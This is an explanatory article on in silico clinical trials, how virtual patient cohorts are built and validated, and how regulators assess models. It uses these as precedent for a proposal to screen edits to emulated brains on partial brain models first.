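# In silico clinical trials and virtual patient cohorts as precedent for screening brain edits

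## Virtual patients, brain emulations and the proposal to screen edits

An in silico (computer-simulated) clinical trial tests a treatment on models of patients. Developers of drugs and medical devices use such trials before, alongside and occasionally instead of tests on animals and people.

Whole brain emulation is a separate project that has not yet succeeded. It aims to build software that reproduces a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. An emulated human mind might be able to suffer, and its operators could alter it by changing numbers in a file. A proposal from the brain emulation literature borrows from medicine's use of simulated patients. Operators would first try each alteration on a model of part of a brain and discard the harmful ones before any whole mind undergoes them. People can check the record of simulated trials to help judge whether medicine's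 experience supports this plan. The emulation side of the comparison rests mainly on argument, with a little evidence from recent work on flies, because nobody has emulated a human brain.

### Virtual patients, cohorts and twins

Every in silico trial starts from a patient model, a set of equations for the body or the part of it relevant to the treatment. The equations contain parameters, such as the stiffness of a tissue or the rate at which the body clears a drug. Modellers fix some of these at average values and vary the others from person to person, and each complete set of values is a virtual patient.

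*Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines a virtual cohort as any set of virtual patients. It defines an in silico clinical trial as any computational study that evaluates a medical intervention on such a cohort. The paper notes that the field has no agreed definition, and its own sets no minimum for the number or variety of patients. Here it is more useful to reserve "virtual cohort" for a set of virtual patients chosen so that their variation matches a real population, because a doctor would learn little about a varied population from three hundred near-identical models.

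Modellers can draw a virtual patient's values from a statistical distribution, which makes the patient synthetic, or fit them to one real person's data, which makes it a digital twin. In *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that, strictly speaking, a digital twin is a model that doctors keep updating with the patient's new data and use to guide treatment. They know of no in silico trial whose models fully meet that standard. The looser sense is common and is enough here, because the comparison with emulation depends on a twin copying one individual.

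Type 1 diabetes illustrates the difference. People with the disease make too little insulin and must take it, increasingly through a pump controlled by an algorithm. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator of glucose and insulin, and Balmus and colleagues describe its cohort of 300 virtual patients, made up of 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The 2008 version had 13 differential equations and 26 free parameters per patient. An engineer can test a new pump algorithm on all 300 and count how many develop dangerously low blood sugar, which is a result about the population. In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of such algorithms.

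Suppose a patient, Anna, has a twin, a similar model fitted to her own glucose readings, insulin doses and meals. She can ask what would have happened last Tuesday had she taken a smaller dose at dinner, and the answer applies only to her. The Virginia group tested twins of this kind in a randomised trial of 72 people with type 1 diabetes. According to the University of Virginia's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn’t Automation* (2026), time in the target glucose range rose from 72% to 77%, and HbA1c, a blood marker of average glucose over some months, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. The researchers also used the twins to retune participants' insulin delivery during the trial, so the gain reflects the whole intervention and is at best indirect evidence that any single twin predicted its owner's glucose correctly.

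Running a pump algorithm on 300 simulated patients to reject a bad algorithm is a form of screening, but in drug discovery "virtual screening" means ranking molecules by how likely they are to bind a biological target, usually a protein. *Integrative Computational Chemistry Approaches in Modern Drug Discovery* describes two ways of doing this. Chemists can compare each candidate with molecules already known to be active, or they can use a computer to fit each candidate into the protein's three-dimensional structure ("docking") and score the fit. Libraries now contain billions of molecules, too many to dock one by one with reasonable computing resources. In *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens*, researchers therefore docked a sample, trained a machine-learning model to recognise the high scorers, and used it to pick out promising molecules from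 the rest. Docking does not simulate a patient, so a high rank makes a molecule worth testing but does not show what it would do in a body. Screening brain edits aims instead to find and discard harmful candidates.

### From the laboratory to phase 3

A drug candidate selected by chemists next goes through laboratory and animal testing, which the FDA's *The Drug Development Process* says answers basic questions about safety. Before testing the drug in people, the developer applies to the FDA. The agency's guide to clinical research, *Step 3*, lists animal and toxicity data among the application's required contents, though in 2022 Congress amended the law to also name other kinds of evidence, including computer models. Reviewers have 30 days to look at the application and can halt the study if it would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk.

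Human testing then runs in three phases, which may overlap. US regulations (*Phases of an investigation*, eCFR) state the purpose of each phase, and the FDA's guide gives rough figures for how many drugs get through.

| Phase | What it asks | Usual number of people | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How does the human body handle the drug, and which side effects appear as the dose rises? | 20 to 80 | about 70% |
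| 2 | Does it work in patients with the disease, and what are the common short-term side effects? | up to several hundred | about 33% |
| 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks in a larger group, where rarer and slower harms can show? | 300 to 3,000 | 25 to 30% |

Multiplying those shares leaves six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1. Companies abandon some of the others for commercial reasons, but all of them had passed laboratory and animal tests and been given to people. A screen is a test meant to discard candidates before a more expensive or more dangerous test, and a false pass is a harmful candidate that gets through it. Researchers expect false passes from animal screens, so they keep phase 1 small and monitor it closely.

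A simulated trial can enter this sequence at several points. *Advancing in Silico Clinical Trials for Regulatory Adoption and Innovation* (2025) discusses reducing, refining and partially replacing both animal and human trials. In the diabetes case, the simulator replaced the animal trials but not the human trials.

### What a brain emulation is, and how far the work has got

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) gives what is probably the standard account of the project. Researchers would scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model with "an internal causal structure that is essentially the same as the original brain". Matching the causal structure is the demanding part. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original, from a simulation,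 which only has to produce the right behaviour. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up.

Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. A partial brain model simulates only some regions or functions. It may cover a small circuit, one brain area, or several interacting areas, and it need not meet the causal standard for an emulation.

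By that measure, the field was still working on small animals in late 2025. Researchers had complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, for the nematode worm and the fruit fly. No one had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, puts the whole mouse brain at about 70 million. A human sample of similar size had yielded 104 fully checked neurons. One obstacle was the cost of human proofreading, which a 2023 estimate cited by Schons put at $7 billion to $21 billion for a mouse connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better automated tracing has since cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, at least for cubic-millimetre volumes. The Allen Institute's *How far are we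 from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

Brain emulation work has moved fastest on the fly. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons. Within days people were posting videos of the "fly brain" playing computer games, although nobody had uploaded a fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) reviewed the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most had no full loop from sensation to movement.

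A more serious result came in October from *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026). The team turned the connectome of a female fly into a network of 172,433 simple spiking neurons, took every parameter from an earlier published model, and ran the network in a simulated body without training it. Twenty simulated flies searched nine walled arenas for 32 sources of odor and reached 95% of them. The flies reached only 18% when the team shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number and type of connections. They reached 2% when the team replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off.

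The shuffled control matters because lifelike movement alone proves very little. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm's connectome attached to a simulated fly body, with a trained artificial network translating between them. The hybrid walked like a fly but was biologically meaningless. Minnick and colleagues trained nothing and showed that much of their model's movement depended on the measured wiring, so the most serious part of that criticism does not apply to it. Their model is still well short of an emulation. In tests without the simulated body, seven of 15 pathways whose role in the real fly is known met every criterion. Some of the others needed something that a wiring diagram lacks, such as an electrical connection between two cells or ongoing background activity.

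### Three edits to an emulated brain

A brain edit is a deliberate change to the parameters or wiring of an emulated brain. Fly modellers already make such changes to their far simpler networks. With the wiring exactly as read, an odor activated 68% of the simulated fly's Kenyon cells, the neurons that store smell memories, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. Minnick and colleagues applied a gain of 0.15 to the output of one class of neuron, and the median across eight odors dropped to 6.8%. A gain is the factor by which a connection or pathway multiplies its signals.

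Lowering the gain of a pain pathway in an emulated human would be the same sort of operation. The operator would scale down the synapses that carry injury signals to the regions that produce the feeling of pain. The edit is meant to reduce suffering, but it could also stop the person from noticing injuries or dull other feelings that depend on the same regions.

An edit to raise working-memory capacity is harder to specify. Working memory holds a few items in mind for some seconds, such as a phone number someone is about to dial. In one common theory, groups of neurons keep each other active after the stimulus has gone, so an edit might strengthen the connections between them. Too much strengthening could leave the neurons unable to stop firing. Something similar happened in the unadjusted fly network, where faint input from the smell receptors switched on most of the Kenyon cells, and they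 kept firing after the input ended.

Altering a motive, such as making an emulated worker more loyal to its employer, is the hardest of the edits. No one knows which synapses hold loyalty, which presumably draws on memories, attachments to particular people and judgments about what they deserve. The closest example in the fly is a much simpler learned reversal, in which weakening certain synapses turned approach to an odor into avoidance. A loyalty edit may also do harm by working exactly as its designer intended, a problem that the pain and memory edits mostly avoid.

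### The screening proposal

The case for caution starts from how exposed an emulated mind would be. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, takes up Sandberg's observation that anyone with access to the computer could erase or change such a mind, and compares its dependence with that of a very small child, except that it might last for the mind's whole existence. He also reports the worry of several philosophers that researchers might create suffering without being able to recognise it. An operator who tries out edits directly on a whole emulation could therefore do serious harm and not know it. The screening proposal puts a cheaper and, one hopes, harmless test in front:

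1. Specify the edit: which parameters or connections change, by how much, and to what end.
2. Apply it to a partial brain model that contains the regions the edit targets.
3. Measure the effects against limits set in advance.
4. Discard the edit if it breaks any of them.
5. Only then run a surviving edit on a whole emulated mind.

For the pain edit, the partial model might cover the pathway from the spinal cord to the first few brain regions it reaches. The operator would feed in a standard injury signal and check that the response falls by the intended amount, that strong signals still get through, and that responses to touch and temperature do not change. The partial model serves the same purpose as animals or a virtual cohort in medicine, and the first whole mind to receive the edit is comparable to a phase 1 volunteer.

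The plan assumes that a partial model contains no one who could be hurt. It also works only if an edit's harm shows up in the parts of the brain that the model includes. A pain edit that flattens mood through regions outside the model would meet every limit in step 3 and be wrongly passed on to the whole mind.

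## How a virtual cohort is built and given a trial

To build a virtual cohort, modellers need a model of the patient, many sets of parameter values for it, and data from real people to check the mix of virtual patients against. They choose the model first, and that choice limits which treatments they can test.

### What each type of model can extrapolate to

Virtual drug trials usually rest on differential equations, which describe how fast each quantity in the body changes. One equation might set the rate of change of a drug's blood concentration equal to the rate at which the gut absorbs the drug minus the rate at which the liver and kidneys remove it. Other equations describe the drug's effects, such as how fast it kills tumour cells while the remaining cells divide. In *A practical guide for the generation of model-based virtual clinical trials*, Craig, Gevertz and colleagues (2023) consider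 these effects harder to model than the concentration. Mouse experiments provide tumour growth curves to fit, but such curves rarely exist for humans, so modellers must rely on whatever biological markers doctors can readily collect.

Device trials more often start from anatomy. Modellers convert a scan, for example of an artery, into a three-dimensional mesh and use the laws of mechanics to compute how blood flows through it with and without an implant.

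A statistical model predicts outcomes from their associations with patient characteristics in patient records, without equations for causes. Pathmanathan and colleagues place physical and statistical models on a spectrum, because many physical models contain parts fitted to data. The part that links a computed quantity to a clinical outcome is usually fitted. For example, a model can compute the stress in a tissue from mechanics, but patient records are needed to estimate how often a hospital admission follows that much stress.

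These approaches differ most on treatments that nobody has yet received. With equations, a modeller can represent a new drug by changing the process it acts on, for example by raising the rate at which the liver clears cholesterol. A physics-based model can likewise simulate a new implant, because the same physical laws govern blood flow around it. A statistical model trained on patients who took older drugs does not represent the new mechanism, and its predictions are most reliable for similar patients on similar treatments.

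Craig and colleagues point out that a virtual trial can sort patients only by differences already in the model, so it cannot discover a new factor that affects safety or efficacy. If a drug damages the liver but the model doesn't include liver damage, no virtual patient will show it.

### Plausible patients

Craig and colleagues recommend fixing parameters whose published values agree, such as a drug's half-life, and those that barely affect the output. They suggest varying those that differ widely between people or strongly affect the output, such as a tumour's growth rate. Modellers identify the influential parameters with a sensitivity analysis, in which they change the parameters' values and measure how much the output changes.

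To create synthetic patients, modellers can fit the parameter distributions to real patients' values or base them on averages and ranges from published studies. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that little has been published on how parameters vary together, so modellers who rely on published studies will probably draw each parameter independently. A cohort made this way can include combinations that no living person has, such as a very small body with a very large heart.

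Varying even a few parameters within reasonable-looking ranges can produce impossible patients. In *Potential Issues With Virtual Populations When Applied to Nonlinear Quantitative Systems Pharmacology*, Duffull and Gulati (2020) built a toy model loosely based on glucose and insulin, in which one substance triggers the release of a second, which lowers the first. They varied only two of the model's nine parameters, the half-lives of the two substances. After a disturbance resembling a meal, half of the virtual patients overshot into the equivalent of low blood sugar, and a quarter settled at a level different from their starting level.

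Modellers therefore check outputs as well as inputs. The standard method comes from quantitative systems pharmacology, a branch of drug modelling that combines a drug's concentration and effects with the workings of the disease. Allen, Rieger and Musante (2016), in *Efficient Generation and Selection of Virtual Populations in Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Models*, define a plausible patient as a parameter set for which every parameter, and every output that researchers could measure, falls within a biologically plausible range. They start from a random guess within the parameter ranges and let a search adjust it. The search minimises

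g(p) = Σ max{ (Mᵢ(p) − (lᵢ + uᵢ)/2)² − ((uᵢ − lᵢ)/2)², 0 }

where p is the parameter set, Mᵢ(p) is the model's value for output i, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest plausible values of that output. Each term compares the output's distance from the middle of its range with half the width of the range. If the plausible range for LDL cholesterol were 50 to 200, a value of 230 would contribute 105² − 75² = 5,400, and a value of 180 would contribute nothing. The search can stop as soon as every output is inside its range, wherever that happens to be. Searches from different starting points therefore end in different places, which gives the variety that a cohort needs.

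Finding plausible patients takes a lot of computation when a model is slow or has many parameters. *Mathematical modeling of antihypertensive therapy* describes a blood-pressure model with 57 inputs and 54 outputs to keep in range. Sampling at random would have meant running a huge number of candidates and rejecting most of them.

### Matching a real population

Plausible patients are possible people in the wrong proportions. A search may return as many with extreme cholesterol as with ordinary cholesterol. Allen and colleagues correct this by keeping each plausible patient with a probability proportional to

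(density in the real population) ÷ (density among the plausible patients)

where "density" means how common patients with those characteristics are. Suppose a modeller has 10,000 plausible patients and sorts them into three bins by LDL cholesterol:

| LDL | Share of real population | Share of plausible patients | Ratio | Chance of keeping | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1,000 of 5,000 |
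| Medium | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3,000 of 3,000 |
| High | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1,000 of 2,000 |

Dividing each ratio by the largest, 2.0, gives the probability of keeping a patient from that bin. The 5,000 patients who remain are 20% low, 60% medium and 20% high, like the real population. If the medium bin had held only 100 plausible patients, the modeller could have kept only about 167 in all while matching those proportions, and if it had held none, no selection rule could have filled it.

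Allen and colleagues tried the rule on a published model of cholesterol metabolism, using LDL, HDL and total cholesterol from a US national health survey as the target. They generated about 300,000 plausible patients and kept about 2% of them. The cohort matched the survey closely, including the correlations between the three measures. But selection hardly narrowed the range of the underlying parameter values, so a cohort can match real cholesterol levels with the wrong mix of causes.

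An older alternative keeps every plausible patient but gives some more weight in the averages. In the table, each medium patient would count as 2.0 patients and each low patient as 0.4. A few patients can then dominate the averages. If only 100 of the 10,000 were medium, those 100 would have 60% of the total weight, and a few bad parameter sets among them could shift the result noticeably.

Modellers still use the Allen rule widely. *No One-Size-Fits-All* (D'Agaro, Righetti and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of generating plausible patients, each followed by Allen's selection step, on three models. No method was best on every model and measure. A random-walk method was the fastest on the cholesterol model, taking about 185 seconds for 10,000 plausible patients. On a model of colon movement it took more than 10,000 seconds, while a method that pre-screened candidates with a quick statistical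 approximation took about 1,500.

A cohort that matches untreated patients may still respond incorrectly to treatment. Where trial data exist, modellers can match the treatment response as well. *Leveraging quantitative systems pharmacology modeling for elranatamab regimen optimization* describes this for a drug against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The modellers began with 10,000 random parameter sets and selected virtual populations of about 120 patients, whose statistics matched those of patients in two trials on the same dosing schedules.

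In *A virtual cohort framework with applications to adoptive cell therapy*, Anderson, Bazargan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to more than 10,000 virtual mice with bladder cancer. They simulated each mouse with no treatment, with chemotherapy, with an infusion of immune cells, and with both treatments together. A mouse entered the cohort only if its results were realistic in all four cases.

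### Running the trial

The researchers then write a protocol, much as they would for a real trial, starting with who is eligible. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a virtual trial of a device for brain aneurysms that started with more than 300 anatomies taken from scans. Eligibility criteria cut these to 82. The researchers simulated each anatomy at normal and at high blood pressure, which gave 164 virtual patients with 82 different anatomies.

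Researchers next set the doses. *Safety and Performance Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System* describes 60 virtual patients taking imatinib, a leukaemia drug. A typical patient clears the drug from 11 litres of blood an hour, and clearance varies between patients by about 33%. On 400 mg a day, a typical patient's average concentration settles at about 1.5 mg per litre, which is the daily dose divided by the volume cleared in a day, 400 ÷ (11 × 24). A patient who clears the drug 33% faster averages about 1.1 mg per litre. The researchers also added random error to each simulated blood test, because real tests never measure the concentration exactly.

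Real patients skip doses and leave trials. A simulation can allow for this by giving each virtual patient a chance of dropping out, ideally one that rises with side effects. With a 2% chance each month, about 78% of patients would remain after a year. If the protocol omits dropout, everyone takes every dose, and an effective drug will tend to look better than it would in practice.

The definition of the endpoint can also change a trial's result. Craig and colleagues gave 100 virtual patients, modelled on mice with melanoma, three injections of a tumour-killing virus two days apart. They counted any tumour that shrank below its starting size as a response, whereas the usual clinical criteria require a reduction of at least 30%. At ten times the dose used in the mouse experiment, 29% of the virtual patients responded, and it took 87 times the mouse dose for all of them to respond. Even with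 this looser definition, they judged the necessary doses likely to be prohibitively high.

In a simulation, each virtual patient can receive both the treatment and the control in two otherwise identical runs, which no clinic can do. A real trial compares two groups of different people and estimates an average effect. The paired runs give an effect for each virtual patient, so researchers could notice that a drug with a good average result harms one patient in twenty. An operator testing a brain edit would want the same comparison, between a partial model with the edit and the same model without it. Pairing removes the error caused by differences between patients, but both runs share any mistakes in the model.

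### Why models that fit the same data can disagree

Suppose a simple model of LDL cholesterol has two parameters. The body produces LDL at a rate P and clears a fraction C of it per day, so the level L changes as

dL/dt = P − C × L

and settles where production and clearance balance, at L = P/C. A patient has a steady level of 200 mg/dL. Overproduction and slow clearance explain it equally well:

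| Explanation | P (mg/dL per day) | C (per day) | Level now | Level on a drug that adds 0.5 to C | Level on a drug that halves P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overproduction | 200 | 1.0 | 200 | 133 | 100 |
| Slow clearance | 100 | 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The drug that speeds up clearance is enough to reach the doctor's target of 100 under only one of the two explanations. Measuring the steady level again, however accurately, will not show which explanation is right. A trial of the drug that halves production would not help either if the researchers measured only the final level, since both versions of the patient end at 100. Frequent measurements during the trial could distinguish the two versions, because the level approaches its new value twice as fast when C is 1.0.

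Allen and colleagues give a real example. Statins reduce cholesterol production, while PCSK9 inhibitors, a newer class of drug, increase its clearance. A modeller creating a virtual patient with high cholesterol can attribute it to high production or slow clearance, and that choice may decide which drug appears to work better.

Modellers call parameters like P and C non-identifiable when the data cannot determine their values. The problem is structural if even perfect data of the available type would not be enough, as with steady cholesterol readings here, and practical if the data are too few or too noisy. Anderson and colleagues found the structural problem in their own bladder-cancer model. Ultrasound gave them only the total volume of each tumour, and even perfect scans could not have determined all the parameters for cancer cells and immune cells. Separate measurements of each cell type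 and of the chemotherapy drug could have determined them. Craig and colleagues describe a practical case, in which several parameter sets for a cancer immunotherapy model fit 31 days of tumour measurements well but gave very different predictions for the period afterwards.

Some modellers conclude that only identifiable models have predictive power. Sher, Niederer and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Perspective on the Importance of Parameter Identifiability*, take this concern seriously but do not think the field should abandon non-identifiable models. They separate interpolation, such as predicting the response to a dose between two tested doses, from extrapolation, such as predicting the effect of a new drug combination. Non-identifiable parameters matter less for interpolation than for extrapolation. But extrapolation may also require a large, poorly constrained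 model, because a simple one may leave out the relevant mechanism. I find no way around this tension in their account. Better experiments can ease it, but they take time and money.

Predicting the effect of a brain edit requires extrapolating from normal activity. Many settings of a partial brain model may reproduce normal recordings, but those settings could give different predictions of what happens when the gain of a pain pathway drops. Sher and colleagues think a poorly constrained model can help researchers decide which compound to test next, but they do not suggest using it to rule compounds out, which is how the screening proposal would use its models. This is less of a problem for brain edits, since an operator who wrongly discards a harmless edit may lose little. Passing a harmful one would be worse. To guard against that, the operator could simulate each edit on every setting that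 fits the data and discard it if any simulation shows harm, although this covers only the settings already found.

### Variation between patients and uncertainty about the model

A virtual cohort might have 500 overproducers and 500 slow clearers, all with an LDL level of 200. The drug that speeds up clearance brings half of them down to 100. If half of real patients overproduce cholesterol, that result is correct. But the modeller may have included both types because nobody knew which cause was more common. In that case, the drug might work for nearly all real patients or almost none, rather than half.

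Sher and colleagues distinguish natural variation, which further research cannot remove, from lack of knowledge, which it can reduce. Many cohorts mix the two. In the virus trial, Craig and colleagues drew three parameters from bell curves whose standard deviation was a quarter of the average. They chose that spread rather than measuring how much tumours differ. The data also did not determine one of the three parameters, the infectivity of the virus. Craig and colleagues accepted this because varying infectivity could produce meaningful differences in response between virtual patients. The 29% response rate therefore reflects both differences between tumours and gaps in the modellers' knowledge, in unknown proportions.

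Researchers can separate variation between patients from uncertainty about the model by running the trial in two loops. They pick one version of the model that fits the data, run a whole cohort through it and record the response rate, then repeat with other versions that fit. Differences between patients within a run show the variation, while the uncertainty shows up as changes in the response rate from run to run. *Building virtual patients using simulation-based inference* applies a related idea to individuals. Its method gives a probability distribution over each real patient's parameter values instead of a single best fit, so researchers can see how uncertain they are about one person before comparing that person with others.

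Adding virtual patients reduces only random sampling error. Suppose a drug works in 30% of real patients, but a wrong equation in the model makes it work in 50% of virtual ones. A trial with 100 virtual patients would give an estimate of about 50%, plus or minus 10 percentage points. With 10,000, the margin would shrink to one point, but the estimate would still be about 20 points too high.

A skewed cohort causes the same trouble even when the equations are right. If 80% of one subgroup responds, 20% of everyone else does, and the subgroup makes up a quarter of real patients, the true response rate is 35%. A virtual cohort in which the subgroup makes up half will give 50%, however large the cohort is. Anderson and colleagues warn about over-represented subgroups and use a statistical test to compare the spread of results in virtual and real animals. Allen and colleagues do recommend larger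 cohorts for models with many poorly constrained parameters, because a larger cohort includes more of the responses that the data allow, but choosing between those responses requires new data.

### Cohorts made by generative AI

A generative model trained on real scans or records can produce new ones that follow the same statistical patterns without copying any one person. *Next-generation synthetic trials in hematology with generative artificial intelligence* calls this statistical mimicry and contrasts it with a digital twin. Part of the appeal is privacy, since hospitals may be able to share synthetic data more freely than real patient data.

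*3D cardiac shape analysis with variational point cloud autoencoders* generated 1,000 synthetic hearts whose chamber volumes and muscle mass had averages and standard deviations similar to those of real hearts. A cohort can meet that standard and still lack extreme cases, which matters because an implant that works in ordinary hearts may fail in an unusual one.

*Flow-based conditional cardiac anatomy generation for virtual cohorts* (Kevopoulos, Moscoloni and colleagues, 2026) addresses those extremes. Older generators compress each heart into a short list of numbers and push the lists towards one bell curve that all patients share. This makes new hearts easy to generate but can pull them towards the average. The paper's system, CAN-FLOW, first learns to compress heart shape alone, then learns how the compressed descriptions vary with sex, age and body mass index. A researcher can ask for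 hearts of 60-year-old men with a given body mass index and get a varied set.

The team trained CAN-FLOW and the older type of generator on the same data, from 2,208 healthy participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. CAN-FLOW's coverage of the real range of shapes was about 10% higher. The older generators produced hearts closer to their nearest real match, as expected if they stayed near the common shapes. For a virtual cohort, wider coverage probably matters more than closer matches.

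CAN-FLOW's virtual hearts are all healthy, because the team excluded smokers, people with a body mass index of 30 or more, and people with a history of conditions such as heart disease, diabetes and high blood pressure. The virtual hearts also don't beat, and each shows the heart only at its fullest. A trial of a heart failure device would need models of diseased, beating hearts.

Generated patients can look realistic without being much use for predicting response to treatment. In *Generating Artificial Patients With Reliable Clinical Characteristics Using a Geometry-Based Variational Autoencoder*, three experienced anaesthetists tried to sort 100 patients into real and artificial, and did little or no better than chance. This suggests the records are realistic, but it isn't evidence about how such patients would respond to a new drug.

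Realistic synthetic scans are enough to test AI that interprets scans, because no treatment acts on the patient. *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling* (2025) tested such AI on generated whole-body CT scans of patients with chosen characteristics. The synthetic scans reproduced the AI's acceptable performance on familiar types of patient and its serious decline on unfamiliar ones. To test a drug or an implant, researchers also need a model of what the treatment does to the generated patient.

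## How regulators decide whether a model can be trusted

Regulators accept a model for one stated use. In 2008, the FDA accepted the diabetes simulator for preclinical tests of insulin-pump algorithms. A company that wanted to use the same equations to choose the dose of a new insulin would have needed to justify the model again, because the new question would depend on different parts of it and a wrong answer would affect patients differently.

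The main framework for drugs is now M15, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical standards. ICH's regulatory members adopted M15 on 29 January 2026. The FDA issued it in June as *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), and the European Medicines Agency's version, *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), took effect on 23 July. In the United States M15 is a recommendation, and developers may use another approach that satisfies the law. M15 applies to any modelling method that produces evidence about a drug, including machine learning.

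### From a question to a level of risk

Under M15, the developer fills in an assessment table, which it can discuss with regulators while still planning the work. The table starts with the question of interest, such as "What dose should patients with kidney disease take?" The question is about the drug, and the model may supply only part of the answer. The developer then states the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering that question, and describes the model, the data behind it and any other evidence that will bear on the answer. Each question of interest should have its own table.

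The developer then rates the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, medium or high, and justifies each rating. Model influence is the weight the model's results will carry in the decision compared with other evidence. It is generally high if the model is the only evidence. The consequence of a wrong decision depends on how badly side effects or an ineffective drug could harm patients, and on how likely a wrong decision is to cause that harm.

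Model risk combines the two ratings, as these invented examples show:

| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests when to take blood samples in a trial that will take plenty anyway | Low | Low | Low |
| Alone sets the dose of a hay fever drug that is harmless at ten times that dose | High | Low | The developer must argue for a rating |
| Adds support to a large trial of a drug that can stop the heart | Low | High | The developer must argue for a rating |
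| Alone sets the dose of a drug that can stop the heart | High | High | High |

M15 has no fixed rule for the two middle rows. The developer may base the rating on whichever of the two factors matters more, but has to explain why. Two careful teams could therefore rate the same plan differently.

Model risk is the potential harm to the patient from a wrong decision, weighted by how much the decision relies on the model. Pathmanathan explained it this way in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), an FDA webinar on a similar framework for devices. Model risk does not measure how likely the model is to be wrong, so an excellent model and a poor one get the same rating if a developer uses them in the same way. The rating determines how much evidence the developer must produce that its model is good.

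The developer fills in three more entries at the planning stage. Model impact is how far the plan departs from what regulators would normally expect, and a high rating is a good reason to consult them early. Technical criteria are the tests that the model and its results must pass to help answer the question. The developer should set these before running the model, so that it can't choose criteria to fit the results, and should make them stricter when the model risk is higher. Appropriateness is the developer's explanation of why the proposed modelling is a suitable way to answer the question.

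### The engineering standard behind M15

M15 credits some of these ideas to V&V 40, a verification and validation standard for models of medical devices that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. According to Pathmanathan and colleagues, V&V 40 divides the evidence for a model into 23 "credibility factors", such as the quality of the software and the relevance of the tests to the proposed use. For each factor, the developer defines several levels of rigour and chooses one to match the model risk. For example, one factor is the number of samples in the experiments that check the model, and its levels might be a single sample, several samples, and enough samples for a statistical analysis. A medium model risk could justify the middle level.

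V&V 40 has no score above which a model becomes acceptable, and developers have some freedom in deciding how much evidence to provide. Finn Donaldson, who leads a team of device reviewers, said in the FDA webinar that some credibility factors will end up above the level that the risk suggests and others below it. Brent Craven, an FDA scientist, said that deciding how much evidence is enough often comes down to justification and can be subjective.

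The FDA's 2023 guidance on computational models for medical devices builds on V&V 40. That standard is written for models that developers can check against controlled laboratory experiments, but a model of a living patient often can't be checked this way. The guidance therefore recognises eight categories of evidence, including comparisons with individual animals or patients and comparisons of a whole virtual cohort with a real population. It also recommends that a company bring its plan to the FDA before doing the work, so that reviewers can object while the plan is still easy to change.

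The guidance covers physics-based and mechanistic models but not standalone machine learning, according to the FDA's page on its *Credibility of Computational Models Program*. Many simulated trials will probably combine the two, for example by generating virtual hearts with a neural network and then computing the blood flow through them from physical laws. FDA staff advise developers to separate the parts as far as possible and apply the guidance only to the physics. M15 covers both kinds of model, and for machine learning it mentions overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold for new patients.

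Drug modellers had tried the engineers' approach before M15. *Development of best practices in physiologically based pharmacokinetic modeling*, a workshop summary, describes an FDA proposal to apply that approach to models that follow a drug through the body's organs. A white paper, *Scientific and regulatory evaluation of mechanistic in silico drug and disease models*, tested a similar scheme on three real drug development cases.

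### Checking a model of a heart valve

*Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves* shows how developers could apply the FDA's steps to simulations intended to replace laboratory tests of artificial heart valves. A mechanical valve's leaflets swing open when the heart pumps and shut afterwards. The blood and the leaflets affect each other's motion, so the model has to compute both at once. Engineers can test a valve in a pulse duplicator, a laboratory rig that pumps fluid through it in beats. A developer might want to predict how much pressure the blood loses passing through the valve, because a large loss makes the heart work harder.

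Verification means checking that the software solves the model's equations correctly. The computer divides space into small cells and time into short steps, which introduces some error. If the developer halves the size of the cells and the predicted pressure loss changes only from 10.2 to 10.1 mmHg, that error is probably small. The developer can also run the software on a problem with a known exact answer, and neither check requires a real valve.

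Validation means comparing the model's predictions with real observations, called the comparator. In this example, the comparator is the pressure losses that engineers measured in the pulse duplicator. The comparator should be independent of the data that went into the model. A developer who adjusts the friction in the leaflets' hinges until the prediction matches the rig's measurements has calibrated the model, and needs other measurements to validate it. The comparator can also be wrong, so if the model predicts a loss of 10 mmHg and the rig gives 15, the error may be in either.

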